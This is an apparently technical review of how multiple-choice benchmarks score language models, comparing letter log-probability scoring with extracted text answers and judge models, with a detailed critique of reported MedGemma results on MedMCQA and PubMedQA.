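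$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of replies correct, without reading them. They would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.10/0.18 = 0.56.

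Chandak and colleagues tested language models as graders, with and without the answer key, on hard mathematics questions for which a rule-based program could supply the true marks. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) agreed with those marks at a Scott's pi of 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the key, well above DeepSeek-V3's score without it.

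They found the same pattern on science and general-knowledge questions with answers in words, this time using human graders as the standard. When leading models judged without the key, over 80% of their errors were wrong replies marked correct. Grading added little to the cost. Models wrote shorter replies when they weren't shown the options, which often saved more than the judge cost. When given options, they tended to solve the question first, then go back over the options if their answer wasn't there.

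If a question has two good answers and the key lists only one, a judge that follows the key will mark the other wrong. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the judge with a vague answer or several answers at once. In the asthma question, for example, "an obstructive airway disease" would cover both B and C. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer judges can correct a poor reference answer. They describe this as both a benefit and an issue. The score then depends partly on the judge's own medical knowledge.

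Detailed instructions to the judge can help with some of these problems. For one set of open medical questions, Warner and colleagues had the judge decide separately whether a reply makes the same core claim as the reference, includes the necessary details, adds new claims that could affect its correctness, and contains a critical error. A reply fails if it is too vague to establish the core claim. They chose their judges from ten candidates by having people compare the candidates' verdicts blind on the questions where the candidates disagreed most. Gemini 3 Flash did well overall but was far too lenient when it had to give a numerical score.

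### Four replies to the asthma question

The table shows how each method might mark four invented replies. The pattern is crude and takes the first capital A, B, C or D standing on its own. The judge has the answer key, "B. Asthma". The pattern's results follow from its rule, but the other two columns are guesses based on the kinds of error described above.

| Reply | Pattern | Trained classifier | Judge model |
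|---|---|---|---|
| "A classic case of asthma." | A, wrong | B, right | Right |
| "C. Asthma" | C, wrong | B or C | Right if it goes by the diagnosis, wrong if it goes by the letter |
| "I can't diagnose patients. She should see a doctor." | No answer, wrong | Refusal, wrong | Wrong |
| "It could be C, but COPD is rare at 24, and the inhaler helps, which points to" (cut off) | C, wrong | No answer, or B if it finishes the reasoning itself | Wrong, or right if it finishes the reasoning itself |

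This model scores 0 out of 4 with the pattern, which incorrectly matches the English word "A" in the first reply as an option. The other methods could give it a score from 1 to 3.

### Replies without a usable answer

Most benchmarks have no category between right and wrong, so a reply with no extractable answer normally counts as wrong. If a share $u$ of replies has no extractable answer and the model gets a share $q$ of the rest right, its reported accuracy is

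$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - u)\,q$$

If 10% of a model's replies are unreadable and 80% of the rest are correct, the model scores 72% when unreadable replies count as wrong. It would score 80% if the evaluator dropped those replies, and about 74.5% if the evaluator replaced them with random guesses among four options. If a paper reports a text score without the unreadable fraction $u$, readers cannot tell how much of the lost score comes from wrong answers and how much from unreadable replies.

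Refusals can sharply lower a model's text score on a whole subject. *My Answer is C* reports that Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its text score there collapsed, while letter scoring still gave it some credit. The same model refused about half the questions on the opinion survey. Counting refusals as wrong gives "I can't answer that" the same score as a wrong diagnosis. The classifiers in *Look at the Text* have separate labels for a refusal, "I don't know" and "no correct answer", so evaluators who use them can at least report these cases separately.

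A reply can also contain several answer letters. For "B, although C is possible", a program that takes the first letter records B, and one that takes the last records C. A strict evaluator might reject the reply. All three rules are defensible, but the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the choice of rule becomes another way to favor a particular model.

Token limits cut some replies off before the answer. *TCMQA* allows 16 tokens, which is enough for "The answer is B" but not for a reply that starts by discussing the patient's age. Molfese and colleagues still found cut-off replies at 512 tokens, twice the limit Sadanandan and Behzadan set for MedGemma. A low limit is especially unfair to models trained to reason at length, since it can stop them before they choose an answer.

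Raising the length limit won't make every cut-off reply correct. Warner and colleagues found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, so many of the longest replies would probably have ended in a wrong answer anyway.

### Agreement between judge models and clinicians

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to an exam with the options withheld. Five language models filled in the single blank on each of 3,800 medical flashcards. Ten physicians shared the marking of the resulting 19,000 answers, using the reference answers, and nine judge models marked every answer.

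The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for a physician measured against the rest of the panel. So on short factual answers, the best judge was nearly as good as one more physician. The physicians were far from unanimous, with an average kappa of 0.612 between pairs.

Four of the five judge models that had also written answers gave their own answers higher marks than judges from other model families did. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine judge models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, so their abstentions are little help in identifying which marks a physician should check.

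The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of it when judges had the answer key, and *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found none on four sets of clinical cases.

On one of its case sets, Claude agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, compared with 77% between physicians. But the three commercial judges often disagreed about the same responses, even with the same marking scheme. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59%. On a different set of cases, GPT-5 was the most generous of the three, so an evaluator can't correct for a judge by adding a fixed number of points.

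Longer answers are harder to mark. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether answers to Chinese medical questions were usable, and it agreed with human raters 92.36% of the time, not corrected for chance. The team had also revised its marking checklists after reviewing cases where GPT-4o and the raters disagreed, so agreement on new questions might be lower. On long medical writing, agreement was so much worse that the team used the human marks instead. When the two disagreed, GPT-4o had usually accepted an answer that the humans rejected.

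How well a judge performs also depends on what it is assessing. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and a physician checked 500 medical texts for several kinds of error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for confident errors but only 0.44 for misread clues and 0.42 for misapplied medical terms. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found kappas from 0.24 to 0.88, depending on the task. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. It cites a comparison of five judges in which the best one matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

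Clinicians sometimes disagree too much to provide a clear standard. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently marked 50 replies as appropriate or inappropriate and agreed on 37 (kappa 0.47). Any judge must disagree with one of them on each of the other 13 replies, so its average agreement with the two clinicians cannot exceed 87%. All four judge models were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

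## When the two scores agree and why they differ

Letter scoring and text scoring both use the model's next-token probabilities. Under certain conditions they must give the same answer, so when they disagree, at least one of those conditions does not hold.

### The agreement condition

Suppose that an evaluator uses the same prompt $x$ for both methods and writes the reply with greedy decoding. Let $V$ be the model's whole vocabulary and $L$ the four tokens A, B, C and D. The first token of the reply is

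$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in V} P(t \mid x)$$

Letter scoring picks the most probable token in $L$. If $t^*$, the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, is one of the four letters, it is also the most probable token in $L$, so letter scoring picks it. If answer extraction then yields the same letter, both methods record the same option.

In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a question on each of 240 reading passages. The letter with the highest log-probability matched the greedy answer whenever the reply had a readable answer. *MORABLES* (2025), which tests whether models can identify a fable's moral, also reports identical results from the two methods at temperature 0.

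Sampling breaks the rule, because a sampled reply can open with a less probable letter.

An evaluator with access to the probabilities can check whether the most probable token is one of the four answer letters. This is always true if any letter has a probability above 0.5. Adding up the probabilities of the four letters is a slightly weaker check. If each letter has 0.15, the total is 0.60, but the reply opens with "The" if that token has the remaining 0.40. Guo and colleagues treat a total below 0.5 as a warning sign. In their tests, the two checks gave different results in 13 of 1,024 cases.

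### How the answers come apart

On the earlier asthma question, the model could instead give 0.60 to "The", 0.19 to C and 0.11 to B, with the last 0.10 spread over everything else. Letter scoring then records C, which is wrong. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and might produce "The most likely diagnosis is asthma, so the answer is B", which is right.

If every reply that opened with "The" or "B" gave B as its answer, the model would answer B in 71% of sampled replies, even though a reply is more likely to open with "C" than with "B".

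With greedy decoding, a disagreement needs at least one of these:

- The reply opens with something other than an answer letter, or with a letter that isn't meant as the answer.
- The model writes a different token form of the letter from the one the evaluator looked up.
- Answer extraction misreads the reply, as in the examples in the previous section.
- The two methods use different prompts or chat templates. (A chat template is the formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply.)

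Models differ greatly in how they begin their replies. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* measured how often a model's most probable first token on MMLU was a valid answer letter. It then repeated the test with an *answer stem*, a phrase the evaluator places at the start of the model's reply. The stem was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

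| Model | Opens with a letter | With the stem | Letter scoring accuracy | With the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% when its answer was taken from the letter probabilities, even though its most likely first token was not an answer letter on nine out of ten questions. The ranking of the letters was clearly informative, but taking it after the stem gave a higher score. Qwen 2 7B already began most of its answers with a letter and gained almost nothing from the stem.

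The biggest change was for Gemma 2 9B, which went from 33.9% to 72.1%. Most of that gain didn't require a stem, because a prompt asking the model to answer only with one of the options gave 70.2%. The paper describes the gains from the stem as consistent across models and datasets, but some scores fell. Gemma 7B dropped from 77.5% to 64.3% on a benchmark of moral stories.

How the model opens its answer also depends on the prompt, so the 9.5% on MMLU isn't a fixed property of Llama. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge to pick the better of two responses. The prompt asked for exactly one character, and on 99.8% of pairs the model would have opened with a valid label whichever response came first.

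Even when the first token is a valid option letter, it may not be the model's answer. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token is the article "A", but the answer is C. A model can also name one answer and then switch to another. Villuri and colleagues found that their judges started with one label and ended with the other in up to 5.5% of the pairs they checked.

When a model reasons in its reply, the first token may have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The model's most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995. Forcing the model to start with its twentieth most likely token, which had a probability of about 0.0000003, hardly changed its accuracy.

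### The wrong token or the wrong question

The placement of a space can break the agreement condition. When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the evaluator can add a space to the prompt and look up "B", or leave it out and look up " B", a single token that includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models, and all of them scored higher on MMLU with the space inside the letter token, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. This moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

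On Guo and colleagues' reading questions, the two forms, which differ by a space, gave the same answer 96% to 98% of the time. The 2% to 4% mismatch is as large as many of the differences between models on leaderboards.

Guo and colleagues also show that a prompt can cause the scorer to score the answer to a different question. They showed a model a short note and a multiple-choice question, then asked it to forecast how many out of 100 readers of the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and Qwen3 models usually gave a letter first. For Qwen3-4B, the median combined probability of the five numbers was about 3 in a quadrillion.

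The scorer still compared those five numbers and returned a forecast each time. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.49 without an answer stem, no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. With a stem, the AUC was 0.62.

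However, a ranking can still be informative when the options have very little probability. In another test, the researchers asked Qwen3 models whether their own MMLU answers were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the models were usually about to write an answer letter instead. Comparing the probabilities of those two words still predicted which answers were right, with an AUC of 0.66. An evaluator who finds very little probability on the options therefore has to test whether their ranking predicts correct answers.

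### How the accuracy gap relates to the mismatch rate

Suppose that an evaluator scores 100 questions both ways:

| | Text scoring right | Text scoring wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Log-probability scoring right** | 40 | 12 |
| **Log-probability scoring wrong** | 8 | 40 |

Among the 40 questions that both methods get wrong, they choose different wrong answers on 10.

Log-probability accuracy is 40 + 12 = 52%, and text accuracy is 40 + 8 = 48%. The 40 questions that both get right count equally towards each score, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

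$$\text{accuracy gap} = P(\text{only log-probability right}) - P(\text{only text right})$$

The accuracy gap here is 12 − 8 = 4 points. The mismatch rate is 12 + 8 + 10 = 30%, because it also includes the 10% of questions where the two methods give different wrong answers.

The gap between the two scores can't be larger than the mismatch rate, whichever method is ahead, because every question that adds to the gap is also a mismatch. But the gap can be much smaller, because the methods can get quite different questions right and still have equal scores. If each method had been the only one right on 12 questions, the gap would be zero and the mismatch rate would be 34%.

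The split also helps show whether the accuracy gap could be due to chance. *Mind the Gap* tests its accuracy differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one method gets right. There are 20 of those here, split 12 to 8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time, so this gap could easily be chance. With the same percentages on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, the split would be about 153 to 102, and 255 tosses would give a split at least that uneven less than once in 500 tries.

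When a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can't tell how often the choice of method changed the answer. They need the number of questions in each cell, or at least the mismatch rate, to know this.

### What researchers found in 2024

Two groups measured both scores on general benchmarks in early 2024. The models they tested are now old, but the studies are still the usual starting point for the claim that the two methods disagree.

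In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tested six chat models on MMLU with a prompt to select one option and "only give a single letter". They generated each reply with greedy decoding, extracted its answer with a trained classifier, and compared that answer with the most probable letter at the first token. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues added Gemma 7B, using the same instruction.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Letter scoring | Text scoring | Accuracy gap |
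|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | −20.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% | −6.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | −7.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% | −1.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | −0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% | −0.4 |

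All seven models scored higher with text scoring than with log-probability scoring. The gap was large only where the mismatch rate was high, meaning that the two methods often selected different answers to the same question. Larger Llama models had lower mismatch rates.

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods chose different answers on more than half the questions, but their scores were only 6.1 points apart. By the arithmetic above, the share of questions that only letter scoring got right could be anywhere from zero to about 23%, and the published figures don't narrow that range. *Look at the Text* also gives this model's text score as 43.1% instead of 41.0%, with the same letter score and no explanation.

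Refusals make the Llama 2 7B result harder to interpret. Text scoring would probably have been further ahead without the 895 "moral scenarios" questions that the model refused.

Gemma's letter score of 30.2% is close to guessing, but it probably reflects the format of the model's replies more than what the model could answer. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the first token was the wrong place to look for a letter. Llama 2 had a milder version of this problem because it always started with a space token. Reading Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third instead made the letter answers slightly more stable when the questions were altered, but still less stable than the text answers.

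The second group, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared three methods on ten base and chat models. For letter scoring, the prompt ended with "The correct answer is". They also scored each option's full wording with the options listed in the prompt, and they let the model write a reply. These are their zero-shot MMLU results, where "agreement" means agreement with the written answer:

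| Model | Agreement, letter | Agreement, wording | Text accuracy | Letter accuracy | Wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 64.9% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 59.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.2% | 56.1% | 47.2% | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 29.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3% | 26.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 41.6% |
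| Llama 2 7B Chat | 81.4% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 49.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76.2% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.4% | 62.6% | 58.0% | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 84.5% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

LLaMA 1 7B's letter agreement was 25.2%, about what random choice among four options would give. The three Llama 2 chat models matched their written answers more often than their base versions did, but for Mistral 7B the base version matched slightly more often.

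Text scoring beat letter scoring for five of the ten models and lost to it for the other five. Scoring the log-probability of the answer's wording beat text scoring for nine of the ten, by 5.7 to 11.6 points. So even in 2024, text scores were not consistently higher. Which score was higher depended on the model and on whether the evaluator used the log-probability of the letter or of the wording.

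Both groups tested Llama 2 7B Chat on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch rate of 51.4% and a gap of −6.1 points, while Lyu and colleagues found 18.6% and +1.3 points. The difference is most likely due to the prompts. "The correct answer is" works much like an answer stem, so a letter follows naturally, while an instruction to give a single letter still allowed this model to start with "Sure!". The groups may also have extracted answers or applied the chat template differently.

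Lyu and colleagues then added one to five solved examples to the prompts for four models on Belebele, a reading test, and agreement fell for all four. This is surprising because examples should make a model more likely to answer with a letter. Their discussion suggests that they compared letter scores from prompts with examples to written replies from prompts without them. If so, the prompts differed and the agreement condition doesn't apply.

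### What happens when the options move

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or place in the list. If the benchmark places correct answers at random, an unbiased model should get about the same share right whether the correct option is A, B, C or D. *Look at the Text* measures the bias as the standard deviation of those four shares:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} \sum_{\ell \in \{A, B, C, D\}} (r_\ell - \bar r)^2}$$

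Here $r_\ell$ is the share of questions with correct option $\ell$ that the model gets right, and $\bar r$ is the average of the four shares. A model that gets 90% right when the answer is A and 50% right otherwise has a σ of about 17 points.

The researchers also shuffled the options of each question several times and checked whether the model kept choosing the same content. They measured the variation with entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes, 0.81 if one answer in four differs, and 2 if the answers are spread evenly over all four options.

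| Model | Letter scoring | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Text answers were more stable than letter scores for the three models with high mismatch rates, and equally stable for Mistral. Typos and swapped words gave the same pattern with smaller numbers. PriDe, a position-bias correction that estimates and removes the model's preference for each letter, improved letter scoring. But for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where more than half the answers mismatched, text answers were still less biased than the corrected letters.

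Llama 2 7B is stable under text scoring partly because of refusals, since a model that refuses a question in every option order is perfectly consistent. On the subject it refused, the position bias and accuracy of its text answers were both zero.

Examples in the prompt can also introduce bias. On an opinion survey, *My Answer is C* tried a prompt with a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C". Letter scoring then recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

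*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a set of university mathematics questions, argues the opposite. It recommends log-probability scoring partly because comparing all the candidates should reduce the effect of option order. That would be true if the prompt didn't list the options, since they would then have no order. But when the prompt lists them and the letters are scored, comparing the letters' probabilities can't remove a bias already in those probabilities.

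Newer results from Villuri and colleagues suggest why letter scoring is so sensitive. They showed each judge the same two responses in both orders and counted how often the verdict flipped. For three Qwen3 models on one benchmark, on 12% to 49% of pairs, the judge would have started its reply with something other than a verdict label in at least one order. When the verdict on those pairs was taken from the label probabilities anyway, it flipped 89.7% of the time, and 827 of the 829 flips favored whichever response was shown first. When the same judges wrote a reply, the verdict flipped on 47.5% of the pairs.

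When a model is unlikely to output a label next, the ranking of the labels can depend almost entirely on position. The written verdicts were also unstable, since the judges scored near chance on these pairs with both methods. Accuracy over all pairs differed between the methods by less than a point in seven of ten set-ups and by 6.7 points at most, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect of position.

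### Reasoning before the answer

If a model reasons before it answers, the two methods read it at different stages. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ an answer and $r$ a chain of thought that the model might write. The probability that a sampled reply ends in $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Each possible chain counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. Suppose that in 70% of replies to the asthma question, the chain is mainly about the inhaler, and the model then gives B a probability of 0.95. In the other 30%, the chain is mainly about the narrow airways, and the model gives B only 0.20. B's overall probability is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725.

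First-token letter scoring measures the answer without a chain of thought, so its result need not be near 0.725. In the earlier example, B had a probability of 0.11 at the first token and C had 0.19.

A single run of text scoring doesn't calculate the sum either. A sampled reply follows one chain drawn at random, so its accuracy equals the sum only on average over many runs. Greedy decoding follows one fixed chain, which could be one of the 30% that tend to go wrong. To estimate the sum for one question, an evaluator has to sample many replies and count how often each answer appears.

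*Mind the Gap* comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning. It used letter scoring for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with and without a chain of thought before the final "Answer:".

| Prompt | "B" | " B" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Five examples | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| Chain of thought | 69.6% | 70.1% |

Every row uses the same scoring method, but the chain of thought raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points over answering immediately. An evaluator who compared the immediate letter score with a text score from the written reply would have mistaken much of that gain for a difference between log-probability and text scoring. With the chain of thought, the effect of the space also shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5, probably because the model had usually reached an answer by then.

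The same agreement condition applies after the model has reasoned: if the prompt includes that reasoning and the next token is an answer letter, letter scoring and greedy text scoring must agree. Any remaining difference from the first-token score comes from the reasoning, which can lower the score as well as raise it because it can lead the model from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Whether the pattern held for newer models

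The two scores still disagree in newer models, but text scoring's advantage is less clear. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* compared letter scoring with text scoring of open-ended replies for models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. When the reply was prefilled with the answer stem, letter scoring often matched text scoring and sometimes beat it. This suggests that a good part of text scoring's advantage in the 2024 results came from measuring the letters' probabilities at a point where the model wasn't going to write a letter.

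In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of scoring on a task unlike exam questions. They tested whether six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families used the right pronouns for people. Ranking sentences by probability and checking the pronouns in generated text gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases.

Chance could explain much of the roughly 80% agreement, because two methods that both usually find the model correct will often agree anyway. On one of the datasets, the correlation between the two verdicts ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, where 0 means no relationship. The probability test was therefore almost useless for predicting which particular people a model would misgender in its own writing. Some of the disagreement probably comes from random variation among the several continuations sampled for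 each case.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns models that reason at length. Villuri and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode to keep their judges comparable, and Guo and colleagues did the same in their main comparison. *MORABLES* couldn't run its comparison on o3-mini or DeepSeek R1 because their interfaces didn't provide the necessary log-probabilities. Even when log-probabilities are available, the first token of such a model's output normally begins its reasoning, so an evaluator has to switch the reasoning off or wait until it ends. If the reasoning is off, the letter score describes the model in a form that few people use. If the evaluator waits, the agreement condition makes the letter score nearly the same as the text score.

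## Gaps measured on medical benchmarks

On MedMCQA, MedGemma 4B scored 47.6% when Sadanandan and Behzadan had it write its answer and 51.8% when they compared the log-probabilities of the four answer letters. They conclude from this 4.2-point gap that models "know" more than their written answers show. But their explanation for the gap is weak, and MedGemma's developers got a score above 51.8% from written answers.

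### MedGemma's scores on MedMCQA

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the 4B model on all 4,183 validation questions. For text scoring, they used greedy decoding and extracted the first valid letter with a pattern. Their direct prompt asks for just the letter, and their chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to think step by step first. Two other prompts add three solved examples. The "answer-only" prompt contains the question and the options but no instruction.

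| Method | Accuracy | Letter scoring's lead | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 51.8% | | 0.013 |
| Direct | 47.6% | 4.2 | 0.137 |
| Answer-only | 43.0% | 8.8 | 0.096 |
| Chain of thought | 41.9% | 9.9 | 0.275 |
| Three examples, chain of thought | 40.8% | 11.0 | 0.413 |
| Three examples, direct | 35.7% | 16.1 | 0.472 |

Position bias here is the average difference between how often the model picks each letter and how often that letter is correct:

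$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{\ell \in \{A, B, C, D\}} \big| P_{\text{model}}(\ell) - P_{\text{key}}(\ell) \big|$$

The gap between log-probability and text scores could be from 4 to 16 points, depending on which text prompt is used. The text scores from the direct and answer-only prompts differ by 4.6 points, which is more than the headline gap.

The solved examples lowered performance the most. With three of them, MedGemma picked A on 76.0% of questions and scored 35.7%. Always answering A would have scored 32.2%.

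Sadanandan and Behzadan report a letter score of 64.5% for MedGemma 27B on 1,000 MedMCQA questions and say that letter scoring "recovers" 26.3 points. But they have no text score for this model on MedMCQA, and got 26.3 by subtracting its text score on a different benchmark, PubMedQA (38.2%). They also subtract the 4B model's best text score from the 27B model's letter score, which mixes the effects of model size and scoring method. Neither figure is an accuracy gap, so they have no direct evidence for their claim that the 27B model has the knowledge but "its generation pipeline simply fails to express it."

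The PubMedQA text scores look suspiciously low. With the full abstract, the 4B model scored 45.8% and the 27B model 38.2%, on 1,000 questions where always answering "yes" scores 55.2%. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, by MedGemma's developers at Google (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), reports 73.4% for the 4B model and 76.2% for a text-only 27B version on the 500-question test set. Something in Sadanandan and Behzadan's text set-up probably lowered the PubMedQA scores a lot, and it could have lowered the MedMCQA scores somewhat too.

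Part of the PubMedQA experiment also seems to have its labels mixed up. According to the methods and the results table, the 4B model scored 44.5% with only the last half of the abstract and 13.8% with only the first half. This makes sense, since an abstract's results come near the end. Without them, a model might answer "maybe" nearly every time, which would score 11.0%. But in their discussion, Sadanandan and Behzadan treat 44.5% as the score for the first half and advise developers to cut text from the end, which would remove the more useful half if the table is right.

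### Why the two scores differ

Sadanandan and Behzadan give two likely reasons for the 4.2-point gap: writing an answer token by token adds noise, and the extraction pattern fails on some correct replies.

Failed extraction is too rare to explain most of the gap. The extraction pattern found no answer in 1.4% of direct replies, or about 59 questions, while the gap is about 176 questions. Even if all 59 replies had been correct, a gap of about 117 questions, or 2.8 points, would remain. If they had been correct as often as the replies with an extracted answer, counting them would have added only 0.7 points.

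The pattern can also extract the wrong answer from a reply that it counts as readable. In one question, a baby has a white patch in the mouth that leaves a red mark when rubbed, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis (thrush). Under the chain-of-thought prompt, MedGemma went through the options in order, wrote that A, tuberculosis, is rare in children, and moved on to B before hitting the 256-token limit. The pattern recorded A, although MedGemma hadn't chosen an answer yet and had given a reason against A.

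Errors like this probably explain part of the chain-of-thought score. With that prompt, MedGemma's recorded answer was A on 52.3% of questions, as a first-letter pattern would tend to produce when replies start with option A. Every correct answer that the pattern loses makes chain of thought look worse, so the difficulty of extracting answers makes Sadanandan and Behzadan's finding that chain of thought hurts less conservative, although they argue the opposite. With the direct prompt, most replies should be a single letter, so misreading is a less likely explanation for the 4.2 points.

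The noise explanation has a different problem. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it can't add random noise.

The published letter frequencies show that on at least 10% of questions, the written answer was A and letter scoring recorded something else. Letter scoring's bias of 0.013 means the four differences add up to 5.2 points. Overuse and underuse must balance, so letter scoring overused A by at most 2.6 points and picked it on at most 34.8% of questions. Text scoring picked A on 45.9% of questions, or about 45.3% if that figure leaves out the unreadable replies.

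The agreement condition allows that only if the two methods used different prompts, chat templates or letter tokens, or if the replies didn't start with their answer letter.

The most likely cause of the 4.2-point gap is the prompt. Sadanandan and Behzadan say that the two methods differ only in how they extract the answer, but they print no prompt for letter scoring. Their direct prompt appears in two versions. In the template, the options start with "A." and the model has to answer with "just the letter". In the example they describe as verbatim, the options start with "A)" and the model has to answer with "a single letter". If the letter-scoring prompt also differed, the wording could explain the gap. They could check this by running both methods on one prompt and counting how often the most probable first token is an answer letter.

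Their numbers also conflict with each other. To compare the direct and chain-of-thought prompts, they counted how many questions each got right:

| | Chain of thought right | Chain of thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct right** | 1,511 | 750 |
| **Direct wrong** | 512 | 1,410 |

These counts give the direct prompt 2,261 correct answers out of 4,183, or 54.1%, and chain of thought 48.4%. The reported scores are 47.6% and 41.9%, each equivalent to about 270 fewer correct answers, so the difference between the prompts is 5.7 points either way. But if 54.1% is right, the direct prompt beat letter scoring by 2.3 points instead of trailing it, and letter scoring revealed no hidden surplus of correct answers.

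The lower figure is more believable because a separate test in the same paper gave an average of 45.1% for written answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't publish a similar table comparing letter scoring with text scoring, although their main claim depends on that comparison.

The paper's bias figures also need correcting. Applying its formula to its published letter frequencies gives the direct prompt a bias of 0.069, half the reported 0.137. If the reported 0.013 for letter scoring is correct, letter scoring has about a fifth of the direct prompt's bias, which is still a real advantage but smaller than the order of magnitude the paper reports.

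### The reordering result

The paper reports that MedGemma 4B changed its answer 59.1% of the time when the options were moved, and that its accuracy fell as low as 20.2%. These figures look more like a marking error than a real effect, because they are close to what one would get by moving the options without updating the answer key. If they were correct, most written answers would depend on the position of the options, which would be a good reason to distrust text scoring.

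Suppose the model always picks the same option, whichever letter that option has. It is right on 47.6% of questions and wrong on 52.4%. If every option moves down one place, with the last going to the top, each correct answer gets a new letter and counts as wrong under the old answer key. A wrong answer counts as correct if it moves to the correct answer's old letter. That happens to one wrong option in three, so the model scores about 52.4/3 = 17.5%.

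A random shuffle gives each option a one-in-four chance of landing on the old letter, so the score is 25%. If only the wrong options change places, the old key is still correct and the score stays at 47.6%.

| Change to the options | Reported accuracy | Expected with an old key | Reported share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 25.0% | 57.8% |
| Move by one place | 20.2% | 17.5% | 72.9% |
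| Move by two places | 21.9% | 17.5% | 69.7% |
| Swap wrong options only | 47.6% | 47.6% | 36.1% |

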